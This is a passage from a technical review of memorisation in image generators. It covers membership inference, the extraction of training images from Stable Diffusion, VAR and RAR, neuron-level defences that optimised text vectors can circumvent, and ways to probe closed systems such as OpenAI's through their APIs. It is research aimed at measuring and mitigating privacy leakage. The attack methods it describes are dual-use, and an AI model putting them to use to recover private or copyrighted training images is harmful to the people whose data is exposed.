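Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, looked for copies of training images in the output of Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was trained on 160 million images. They generated 500 pictures from the caption of each of the 350,000 training images with the most near-duplicates. A caption normally produces a different picture each time, so repeated pictures were a sign of memorisation. Comparing these with the training data, they found 94 near-copies by a strict measure of pixel distance, and 109 after also checking by eye. Most of the copied images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data.

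They also tested Imagen, a larger diffusion model that Google had not released. It reproduced 23 of its 1,000 most duplicated images. This rate is not directly comparable with Stable Diffusion's far lower one, because the longer list for Stable Diffusion included many images with fewer duplicates. A better comparison comes from a second search, of the training images least like any others, in which Imagen reproduced 3 of 500 and Stable Diffusion none of 10,000. Nasr and colleagues suggest that Imagen memorised more because it was larger, was trained for longer and had a smaller dataset. Memorisation therefore differed greatly even between two diffusion models.

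### Autoregressive and diffusion models trained on ImageNet

*Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 autoregressive models with 8 diffusion models. All 19 were trained to generate images of ImageNet categories, so the researchers knew which images were in the training data. The autoregressive models came from three families: VAR, which predicts an image scale by scale; RAR, which predicts one token at a time but trains on sequences in shuffled order; and MAR, which generates continuous tokens with a diffusion head.

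The researchers began with membership inference, which means deciding whether a given image was in the training data. They used 10,000 training images and 10,000 validation images, and measured how many training images a test detected when it wrongly flagged 1% of the validation images. Guessing would detect 1%. The best test detected 94.6% for VAR-d30, the largest VAR, but no more than 6.4% for any diffusion model. (These figures include a correction from February 2026.)

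For VAR and RAR, the score comes from the difference between the model's predictions with and without the image's category, the same two predictions that guidance uses. The idea came from a test for diffusion models. It worked much better than the best test borrowed unchanged from language models, which had detected only 16.7% for VAR-d30.

A related method, dataset inference, combines the scores of many images to decide whether a model was trained on a whole collection. It needed 4 images for VAR-d30, compared with at least 200 for the diffusion models.

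Kowalczuk and colleagues gave the autoregressive models part of a training image and let them generate the rest. They recovered near-copies only from the largest model in each family: 698 from VAR-d30, 36 from RAR-XXL and 5 from MAR-H. The generated tokens never matched the originals exactly, even though the pictures were nearly identical, so a search for exact token matches would have missed every copy.

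The 698 copies are not directly comparable with the 109 from Stable Diffusion, because Stable Diffusion was given only captions. VAR-d30 had also trained on each of its 1.28 million images 350 times, which gave it many chances to memorise them.

### Size and training length

VAR-d30 has 2.1 billion parameters, about twice as many as the largest diffusion model in the comparison. The table groups models of similar size. The "simple test" uses only the loss from training, without improvements specific to a particular design.

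| Model | Type | Parameters | Images processed in training, with repeats | Detected by the best test | Detected by the simple test | Images needed for dataset inference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SiT-XL/2 | Diffusion | 0.68 billion | 1.8 billion | 6.4% | 1.0% | 300 |
| VAR-d20 | Next-scale | 0.60 billion | 0.3 billion | 9.3% | 1.7% | 20 |
| RAR-L | Single tokens | 0.46 billion | 0.5 billion | 8.7% | 2.1% | 30 |
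| DiMR-G/2R | Diffusion | 1.06 billion | 1.0 billion | 1.2% | 0.9% | 200 |
| MAR-H | Autoregressive with a diffusion head | 0.94 billion | 0.5 billion | 3.4% | 1.6% | 300 |
| VAR-d24 | Next-scale | 1.0 billion | 0.4 billion | 25.4% | 2.2% | 7 |
| RAR-XL | Single tokens | 0.96 billion | 0.5 billion | 26.1% | 3.4% | 20 |
| RAR-XXL | Single tokens | 1.5 billion | 0.5 billion | 49.8% | 5.7% | 8 |
| VAR-d30 | Next-scale | 2.1 billion | 0.4 billion | 94.6% | 5.0% | 4 |

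The reported gap is much smaller among the smaller models. The best test detected only slightly more training images for VAR-d20 and RAR-L than for SiT-XL/2, and the chance that a training image scored higher than an unseen one was 78% or 79% for all three. But SiT-XL/2 had processed three to six times as many images during training, so a diffusion model trained as briefly as the other two would probably have leaked less.

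At about one billion parameters, the best test detected about 25% of training images for the autoregressive models VAR-d24 and RAR-XL, and 1.2% for the diffusion model DiMR-G/2R. DiMR-G/2R may be unusually resistant, because the test detected more for several smaller diffusion models. There is no diffusion model to compare with the two largest autoregressive models.

Model size seems to matter more for autoregressive models than for diffusion models. Its correlation with the detection rate was 0.93 among the autoregressive models and 0.11 among the diffusion models. The corresponding correlations for training length were 0.17 and 0.31. These numbers are only a rough guide because there were so few models, and their size and design varied together.

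### More memorisation or easier measurement

Kowalczuk and colleagues give two kinds of reason for the gap, one of which concerns measurement. An autoregressive model with a codebook gives an explicit probability for every token of an image, and each token provides slightly different evidence. Each measurement of a diffusion model gives only the error for one random sample of noise at one noise level. Errors at different levels are strongly correlated, so further measurements add less evidence.

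An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose training images score higher than unseen ones by a tenth of a standard deviation per token. A test that used one token and wrongly flagged 1% of unseen images would detect 1.3% of training images. If 256 tokens gave independent evidence, the combined difference would be 1.6 standard deviations, and a test with the same error rate would detect 23% for the same model.

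The other reason is that autoregressive models may really memorise more, because they learn from many predictions each time they process an image. Kowalczuk and colleagues argue in support that VAR, which makes 10 predictions per image, leaks less than RAR, which makes 256. They compare VAR-d20 with RAR-L, but this example no longer supports their argument, because VAR-d20 has the higher detection rate in the corrected figures. VAR-d20 is also somewhat larger, so the comparison does not settle the question.

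The simple test was meant to remove any advantage from better-designed tests. It beat guessing on all the autoregressive models and failed on all the diffusion models. Kowalczuk and colleagues take this as further evidence that autoregressive models leak more, but the comparison is still uneven because one pass through RAR gives 256 token predictions, while one pass through a diffusion model gives the error for a single noise sample.

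A noisy loss can also hide a lot of memorisation. Nasr and colleagues trained small diffusion models on half of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures, and compared each image's loss between models that had trained on it and models that had not. This detected about 71% of training images at the same 1% rate of false alarms. At a 0.1% rate, averaging the loss over more noise samples and mirrored pictures raised detection from 7% to 44%, although the models had memorised no more than before. ImageNet models are trained on far more images, so these rates do not apply to them.

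MAR-H is the best evidence that detecting a model's training images is different from the model copying them. It has no token probabilities, and tests detected far fewer training images for MAR-H than for VAR-d24 or RAR-XL, which are about the same size. But MAR-H reproduced five training images, while the other two reproduced none.

Easier measurement therefore probably explains a good part of the difference in detection. The recovered pictures show that the largest autoregressive models memorise training images, but not that diffusion models of the same size would memorise less. A fairer test would give ImageNet diffusion models part of a training image too, and let them fill in the rest.

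### Where the copies are stored

Researchers have traced concepts to particular layers of Stable Diffusion, and they have also looked for the parts that produce memorised images. The first clues came from cross-attention. *Unveiling and Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-image Diffusion Models through Cross Attention* (2024) reports that attention gradually concentrates on the start token for ordinary prompts, while more of it stays on particular words and summary tokens throughout denoising for memorised prompts. In the last denoising step, the end-of-text token's attention map is normally dark, but *Exploring Local Memorization in Diffusion Models via Bright Ending Attention* (2024) reports that it is bright over the copied region of a memorised image.

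*Finding NeMo* (2024) traces memorisation to individual neurons in the value layers of cross-attention. Switching those neurons off prevents most copying. In later tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the model reproduced 98% of memorised images from their captions with the neurons on and 20% with them off. Another method, Wanda, which removes weights from the feed-forward layers, reduced the share to zero.

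Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025), who ran those tests, argue in *Finding DoRI* that such methods only hide the images. They searched for new text vectors, which did not have to correspond to real words, and recovered 99% of the images after NeMo and 72% after Wanda. The same search produced almost no copies of images the model had not memorised, so the vectors were not simply supplying the images.

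They also started the search from 100 random points for one memorised image, and every search found a vector that reproduced it. The model's activations differed between these vectors about as much as they did between prompts for different memorised images. The weights chosen for removal also varied between vectors. Fine-tuning the whole network on many such vectors reduced the share of recoverable images to 2%, compared with 98% for ESD, the concept-erasure method.

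The two sides may not conflict, because NeMo finds neurons that the caption needs to trigger the copy, while the later experiments show that other inputs can produce the same image without them. Disabling those neurons could be enough to prevent copying in a closed system that accepts only text, but not in an open model whose users can supply any vector.

*Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) returns to the idea that memorisation is located in a small part of the model. Its selected heads contain 61% of the neurons that NeMo identifies, and 77% in the first four layers. The significance of this overlap depends on how many heads the method selects, since a random half of the heads would contain about half of the neurons. Both methods also start from memorised prompts, so their agreement is weak evidence about other triggers.

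For autoregressive models, Kasliwal, Boenisch and Dziedzic (2025), in *Localizing and Mitigating Memorization in Image Autoregressive Models*, scored each neuron u by how strongly it responds to one training image compared with the rest:

M(u) = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the neuron's strongest average response to any one image, and μ_rest is its mean response to the others. A neuron with a μ_max of 9 and a μ_rest of 1 scores 0.8. In VAR, high-scoring neurons were in early blocks for the coarse grids and in deeper blocks for the fine ones. In RAR, they were in the middle and later blocks, though the researchers measured RAR only while it predicted the last token.

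They then halved the weights of the highest-scoring neurons and repeated the recovery test.

| Model | Neurons weakened | Copies before | Copies after | FID before | FID after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VAR-d30 | Top 10% | 672 | 110 | 1.97 | 2.58 |
| RAR-XXL | Top 1% | 75 | 68 | 1.48 | 3.21 |
| RAR-XXL | Top 5% | 75 | 26 | 1.48 | 5.12 |
| RAR-XXL | Top 10% | 75 | 13 | 1.48 | 7.3 |

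The result for VAR is fairly convincing, because most copies disappeared with little loss of quality. In RAR, weakening 1% of the neurons more than doubled FID but removed only seven copies, so these neurons seem to matter at least as much for ordinary pictures. Kasliwal and colleagues do not report testing randomly chosen neurons for comparison or searching for other ways to trigger the images, so the objection to NeMo could apply to their results too.

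The number of copies is approximate. The earlier study used nearly the same procedure on RAR-XXL and recovered 36 images, fewer than half as many. Kasliwal and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier setup, which spread the work over several machines and excluded some images.

### Hybrids and unified models

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of memorisation in BAGEL or another large hybrid, or in a unified token model such as Emu3 or Janus. Membership tests need images known to be in the training data and similar images known not to be. Kowalczuk and colleagues left out Infinity because its developers have not fully disclosed its training data, and the same problem affects Emu3 and Janus.

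LlamaGen's ImageNet versions avoid this problem, so testing them would show whether the results for VAR and RAR also hold for the plainest kind of discrete-token model.

BAGEL is probably hard to test, because it gives no probabilities for images. MAR-H is the closest case so far, and its five copies suggest that a failed membership test on BAGEL would not rule out memorisation.

Training with captions may also increase leakage. Kowalczuk and colleagues tested VAR-CLIP, which is the same size as the smallest VAR but was trained on ImageNet pictures with captions. The best test detected 6.1% of its training images, compared with 3.1% for the version trained on categories. This fits earlier findings, reviewed in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, that specific captions are a major cause of memorisation.

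### Copies from closed systems

A closed generator that produces codebook tokens must calculate the probabilities that the strongest membership tests use. Its API normally returns only the picture, so an outsider can't run those tests, although the company could. An outsider also can't fix the first tokens of an image and have the model generate the rest.

Like the open models, a closed model may memorise training images, especially if it is large. Its rate of memorisation could be quite different, because ImageNet models see each picture hundreds of times during training. A commercial model probably trains on a much larger collection with fewer repeats, and its developers may remove duplicates.

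Outsiders can instead look for copies in the finished pictures. In *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, Webster (2023) recovered training images from the closed system Midjourney v4, and from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and DeepFloyd IF. Some were partial copies, which matched most of the original picture but differed in places. These occurred even in systems whose developers had removed duplicates from the training data.

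*Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a membership test that also needs only finished pictures. The test varies an image's caption and measures how closely the generated pictures resemble the original. If the model trained on that image, small changes to the caption should have less effect. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, changing the caption separated training images from others better than changing the image did. The test might also work on token models, where the prompt also guides the whole picture. But when it flags an image as part of a closed system's training data, an outsider usually has no list of that data to check the result against.

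A near-copy is easier to verify if the original is public, but the copy might not come from memory. ChatGPT Images 2.0 can search the web before it generates an image, so researchers would have to turn that feature off to test for memorised images.

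## Testing closed generators from outside

A search for copied training images needs only finished pictures, so it works on a closed system. Most of the other methods covered so far need the weights. To check a finding about a generator's internals on a closed system, researchers must predict how it would show up in finished pictures, then rule out other causes, including the software between the tester and the generator.

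### What an image API returns

According to OpenAI's developer reference page *Images*, a response includes the picture, the settings used and the number of tokens billed, but no token probabilities, hidden states or random seed. The settings listed in OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* don't include a seed either. A tester therefore can't change one word of a prompt while keeping the randomness the same, as researchers do with Stable Diffusion.

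The alternative is to generate many pictures for each version of the prompt and compare averages. A tester would need nearly 400 pictures per version for an 80% chance of telling a 60% success rate from a 50% one. This is affordable at the example price of about 2.5 cents per picture in OpenAI's developer guide, *Image generation*. The API can also send up to three partial images before the final one. These look like intermediate states, but the guide doesn't explain how the system makes them.

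The generator may also receive a different prompt from the one the tester wrote. In the Responses API, a language model calls the image generator as a tool and, according to OpenAI, automatically revises the prompt. The response includes the revised prompt. In OpenAI's example, the user asks for a tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf, and the revision adds that both animals are "cute and friendly". A tester who counted how often the generator makes animals look cute would partly be measuring the language model.

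The Image API takes a prompt directly and returns no revised prompt for GPT image models. The documentation does not make clear whether the API rewrites the prompt. GPT-Image-2.6 also plans each picture before rendering it, by default at the highest of three levels, and does not support summaries of its reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-image-2* says that the model can check its own work when it runs with a reasoning model, so a tester may never see its rejected attempts.

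OpenAI filters all prompts and pictures. When it blocks one, the error message can give the stage at which this happened and a broad category, but not the classifier's score. Suppose a generator draws a certain subject in 40 of 100 pictures, and the filter blocks 30 of those 40. The tester receives 70 pictures, 10 of which show the subject, and measures a rate of 14% instead of 40%. Testers should record blocked pictures separately instead of just trying again.

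Results also go out of date. OpenAI shut down GPT Image 1, the API version of GPT-4o's generator, on 23 October 2026, and has since shut down every other GPT Image model before gpt-image-2. Nobody outside OpenAI can now repeat or extend tests on those models.

### Token counts in OpenAI's earlier models

The documentation contains one clue about how the earlier models worked. A previous edition of OpenAI's *Image generation* guide states that models before gpt-image-2 generate images "by first producing specialized image tokens" and lists how many tokens they produce for each size and quality. The factors in the table are this report's additions.

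| Quality | 1024×1024 | 1024×1536 (portrait) | 1536×1024 (landscape) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 272 = 16 × 17 | 408 = 24 × 17 | 400 = 16 × 25 |
| Medium | 1,056 = 32 × 33 | 1,584 = 48 × 33 | 1,568 = 32 × 49 |
| High | 4,160 = 64 × 65 | 6,240 = 96 × 65 | 6,208 = 64 × 97 |

OpenAI doesn't explain these numbers, but all nine fit a grid of square cells with one extra token per row. Emu3 would produce the same counts for such grids, because it writes a marker at the end of each row. OpenAI also charges different amounts for portrait and landscape pictures with the same number of pixels, which would be unlikely if the pricing formula were unrelated to the model.

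This is good evidence that GPT-4o's generator produced a single grid of tokens, probably row by row. It counts against next-scale prediction, where the total token count would be the sum of several grids. It does not show whether the tokens were codebook entries or continuous vectors, and it does not rule out a diffusion decoder. At low quality, each token covered 64×64 pixels, so a later stage, such as a generative decoder or an upscaler, must have supplied much of the detail.

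gpt-image-2 does not follow this pattern. At high quality, a 1024×1536 image costs $0.165 and a 1024×1024 image costs $0.211, although the first has 50% more pixels. The evidence for using Emu3 as a stand-in is therefore stronger for the 2025 generator than for its successors.

### Turning an internal finding into an outside test

A useful outside test measures something that would be different if the mechanism were absent. Developing one takes three steps:

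1. Disable the mechanism in an open model and look for a change in the finished pictures.
2. Measure the same effect in several other open models, using only their outputs, and check that it separates models with the mechanism from models without it.
3. Measure the effect in the closed system, with controls for prompt rewriting, filters and other possible causes.

Qiu and colleagues' study of made-up names could lead to a test for closed generators. BAGEL and Janus-Pro could draw an object after an edit linked its name to features from pictures of it, but the same edit had no clear effect in two models with reconstruction codebooks. If a closed system represents words and pictures in a common format, it should be able to learn an object's name from pictures in a conversation, then both recognise the object and draw it.

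A tester could show the system photographs of eight unfamiliar objects, each with a made-up name, then ask it to draw each object by name in a new setting and, separately, to name each object when shown it from a new angle. Guessing would be right one time in eight. High scores on both tasks would be consistent with the common format, but also with several other explanations.

| Other explanation | Possible control | What would remain uncertain |
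| --- | --- | --- |
| The generator copies the object from the photographs | Ask for a view that the photographs don't show | The generator may be able to rotate an object it is copying |
| A language model describes the object in words, and the generator draws the description | Give a written description alone in a new conversation and compare the scores | The system may use a better description that the tester can't see |
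| One model names the object and a different one draws it | None through the API | Whether the two tasks share any weights |
| The system already knew the object or its name | Design new objects and test the names first | Very little |

If the system draws the right object 90% of the time from photographs and 70% of the time from a description alone, the description could account for about three quarters of the improvement over guessing.

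Copying is harder to rule out in a closed system. In Qiu and colleagues' experiment, the prompt contained no picture of the object, so BAGEL could get the object's appearance only from the edited name. With a closed system, the photographs remain available throughout the conversation, and starting a new one removes the name as well. A researcher could test how much this matters in BAGEL by blocking attention from the new image to the photographs. If BAGEL could no longer draw the object, a high score from a closed system would be little evidence of a common format.

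The test would also be useless if Lumina-DiMOO passed it, because that is one of the two models in which the edit had no clear effect. A low drawing score from a closed system would be ambiguous, because its language model might not have sent the photographs to the generator.

### Prompt following, knowledge and editing

Published comparisons of open and closed generators can show whether the two kinds fail on the same tasks, though most measure ability and were not designed to test a mechanism. In April 2025, Yan and colleagues ran GPT-4o on GenEval and compared its scores with those of open models.

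| Model | Overall | Two objects | Counting | Colours | Position | Matching colours to objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Janus-Pro | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Emu3-Gen | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.81 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| FLUX.1 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.45 |

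Janus-Pro was close to GPT-4o overall but much worse at counting. Its small lead on position and on matching colours to objects could be due to chance, since GenEval has only about 90 prompts per category. GPT-4o scored closer to the diffusion models on counting and closer to Janus-Pro on position. Emu3-Gen generates tokens in reading order like Janus-Pro but scored only 0.17 on position, so these similarities are not evidence that GPT-4o has a mixed design.

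Janus-Pro's high overall score may also be specific to GenEval. *Steering Visual Generation in Unified Multimodal Models with Understanding Supervision* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) used GenEval2, a revised version intended to reduce scoring errors. Janus-Pro scored 54.5 on GenEval2, below FLUX.1 (67.0) and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (67.8), although it had beaten both on the original.

The open unified models render text so badly that they are poor stand-ins for studying how a closed system produces lettering. On the text category of another benchmark, UniGenBench++, Liu and colleagues list Emu3 at 1.2, Janus-Pro at 2.6 and BAGEL at 7.8 out of 100, compared with 32.8 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. They report no score for a closed generator. OpenAI acknowledges that its models can still have trouble with precise text placement and clarity, but also recommends them for infographics and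 slides.

GPT-4o had a much larger lead on WISE, a benchmark in which the model has to infer what to draw. For example, a prompt about how an octopus behaves in danger calls for a picture of one releasing ink. GPT-4o scored 0.80, FLUX.1 0.50, Emu3 0.39 and Janus-Pro 0.35.

Yan and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's lead to its ability to use knowledge while generating images. But they tested it through the ChatGPT website, where a chat model calls the generator. If the chat model had already put "an octopus releasing ink" in the prompt, the generator would have needed no knowledge of octopuses. A fairer comparison would give the open models prompts rewritten by an equally capable language model.

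Chemistry was the weakest subject for Emu3, Janus-Pro, FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the second weakest for GPT-4o. These models differ widely in design, so their shared weakness probably comes from the difficulty of the questions.

GPT-4o scored 0.929 on the Reason-Edit image-editing benchmark, compared with 0.572 for SmartEdit, the best earlier method. This score can miss unwanted changes in colour and proportions, which Yan and colleagues often found in GPT-4o's edits. The comparison also predates BAGEL.

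### Agreement between drawing and answering

Wang, Zekas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested whether unified models draw and recognise the same facts. They broke 2,000 photographs down into more than 31,000 facts about objects, their attributes and their relations. Each model drew a picture from a description of the scene, and separately answered questions about the original photograph. A language model scored both results for each fact f, giving g_f for drawing and u_f for answering, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement is the average over all facts of

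1 − |g_f − u_f|

The last column below, added for this report, is a rough estimate of the agreement to expect if success at drawing a fact were unrelated to success at answering about it. It treats each fact as either right or wrong.

| Model | Drawing | Answering | Agreement | Expected if unrelated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.795 | 0.740 | 0.706 | 0.64 |
| BAGEL | 0.725 | 0.724 | 0.675 | 0.60 |
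| BLIP3-o | 0.545 | 0.692 | 0.598 | 0.52 |
| Janus-Pro | 0.499 | 0.681 | 0.573 | 0.50 |
| MMaDA | 0.265 | 0.380 | 0.630 | 0.56 |

MMaDA, which generates both text and images by diffusion, shows more agreement between the two tasks than Janus-Pro because it is often wrong on both. Wang and colleagues therefore also weight agreement by accuracy, which lowers MMaDA's score to 0.144, compared with 0.569 for BAGEL and 0.623 for Gemini.

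In all five models, agreement is only 0.06 to 0.08 above the level expected if the two abilities were unrelated. Even this difference could come from facts that are easy in both tasks, such as the colour of a large bus. The similarity between BAGEL's and Gemini's results is therefore little evidence that their internal representations are similar. Wang and colleagues also caution that their test does not isolate what causes a mismatch.

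For OpenAI, GPT-Image-1.5 drew the pictures (0.804) and GPT-5 answered the questions (0.684). Wang and colleagues report no agreement score for this pair.

On crowded scenes, the open models failed mainly by leaving out objects. Wang and colleagues' software matched 89% of the objects in the original scenes to objects in GPT-Image-1.5's pictures, compared with 88% for Gemini, 79% for BAGEL and 62% for Janus-Pro. All four models scored almost the same on relations between matched objects, from 0.906 to 0.917. On GenEval, by contrast, Janus-Pro had a specific weakness in counting.

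The closed systems also differ from each other. GPT-5 answered questions about relations less accurately than questions about attributes (0.658 against 0.700), while Gemini was more accurate on relations (0.789 against 0.708), as were BAGEL and Janus-Pro. An open model that resembles one closed system may therefore not resemble another.

Wang and colleagues suggest that agreement depends on how closely a model's training objectives for text and images are connected. They base this partly on averages by model family, where "pure" autoregressive models have higher accuracy-weighted agreement than hybrids (0.387 against 0.319). But their autoregressive group includes BLIP3-o, which generates images by diffusion. The hybrid group has only three models, and one of them, Show-o, could barely do the drawing task. Without Show-o, the hybrids would average 0.451, higher than the autoregressive group.

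### Distillation from closed generators

An open model can also resemble a closed one because it was trained on the closed model's pictures, a practice called distillation. ShareGPT-4o-Image, for example, is a public collection of pictures generated by GPT-4o, and its creators used it to fine-tune Janus-Pro into Janus-4o. Janus-4o should therefore produce pictures like GPT-4o's, but fine-tuning on finished pictures gives it no information about the computation that produced them.

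Suppose two models with the same mechanism have an 80% chance of producing similar pictures, and two unrelated models have a 20% chance. Finding similar pictures would then multiply the odds of a shared mechanism by four. But if one model had trained on the other's pictures, the chance of similarity might be 80% even without a shared mechanism, and the similarity would leave the odds unchanged.

Models can also share a fault without sharing the component that caused it. Yan and colleagues found an occasional colour bias in GPT-4o's pictures. A model trained on those pictures could learn the same bias, even if the bias came from a decoder that the model doesn't have. Two generators can also come to resemble each other without direct distillation, for example if both train on web pages full of GPT-4o's pictures.

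Distillation can also affect benchmark scores. When Liu and colleagues trained BAGEL further, they excluded BLIP3o-60k, which they describe as distillation-based, because such data could teach a model the prompt templates used in some benchmarks. Their own training method changed BAGEL's behaviour without changing its architecture. During 5,000 training steps, BAGEL's generation expert learned from captions and image features as well as from its usual drawing task. Its GenEval2 score rose from 71.7 to 75.1, so a difference of a few points between two systems is weak evidence about their designs.

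Researchers can still use distilled models to check outside tests. They could run a proposed test on Janus-Pro and Janus-4o, whose architectures are closely related, and examine the relevant mechanism inside both. If fine-tuning moved the result towards GPT-4o's but left the mechanism the same, the test would be measuring the training data. A test whose result did not move in this way would be more trustworthy.

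### The scale gap

Most open unified and token models whose internals researchers have studied have 0.1 to 14 billion parameters. The larger Chameleon model has 34 billion, and HunyuanImage-3.0 has over 80 billion. OpenAI does not disclose the size of its image models. Its prompting guide only describes GPT-Image-2.6 Flare as "the smaller model" and Sunburst as "the base model".

Some evidence suggests that internal findings change with model size. The larger Chameleon depended even more heavily on its end-of-image token than the smaller one, and memorisation was much easier to detect in larger autoregressive models. Because both effects grew with size, it is safer to assume that they also occur in a large closed model than to assume this of effects that weaken, although neither study comes close to covering the full range of possible sizes.

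A model's scores can also improve while its relative strengths and weaknesses stay the same. In Yan and colleagues' WISE results, the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro beat the 1-billion-parameter version in all six subjects, by 0.04 to 0.12, but the order of the subjects from best to worst was the same. GPT-4o's order was different, with its lowest score on questions about time. Making Janus-Pro larger may therefore not be enough to give it GPT-4o's pattern of failures, though two sizes are too few to be sure.

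LlamaGen is better for studying scale because its ImageNet versions share one design but come in several sizes. Researchers could repeat the same intervention at each size and see whether the effect grows, shrinks or moves to other layers.

Outsiders can make a limited comparison of this kind using Flare and Sunburst. If a fault that appears in small open models is also more common in Flare than in Sunburst, it may become rarer with size in closed systems too. But OpenAI may have trained the two models differently or distilled one from the other, so the difference could have another cause.
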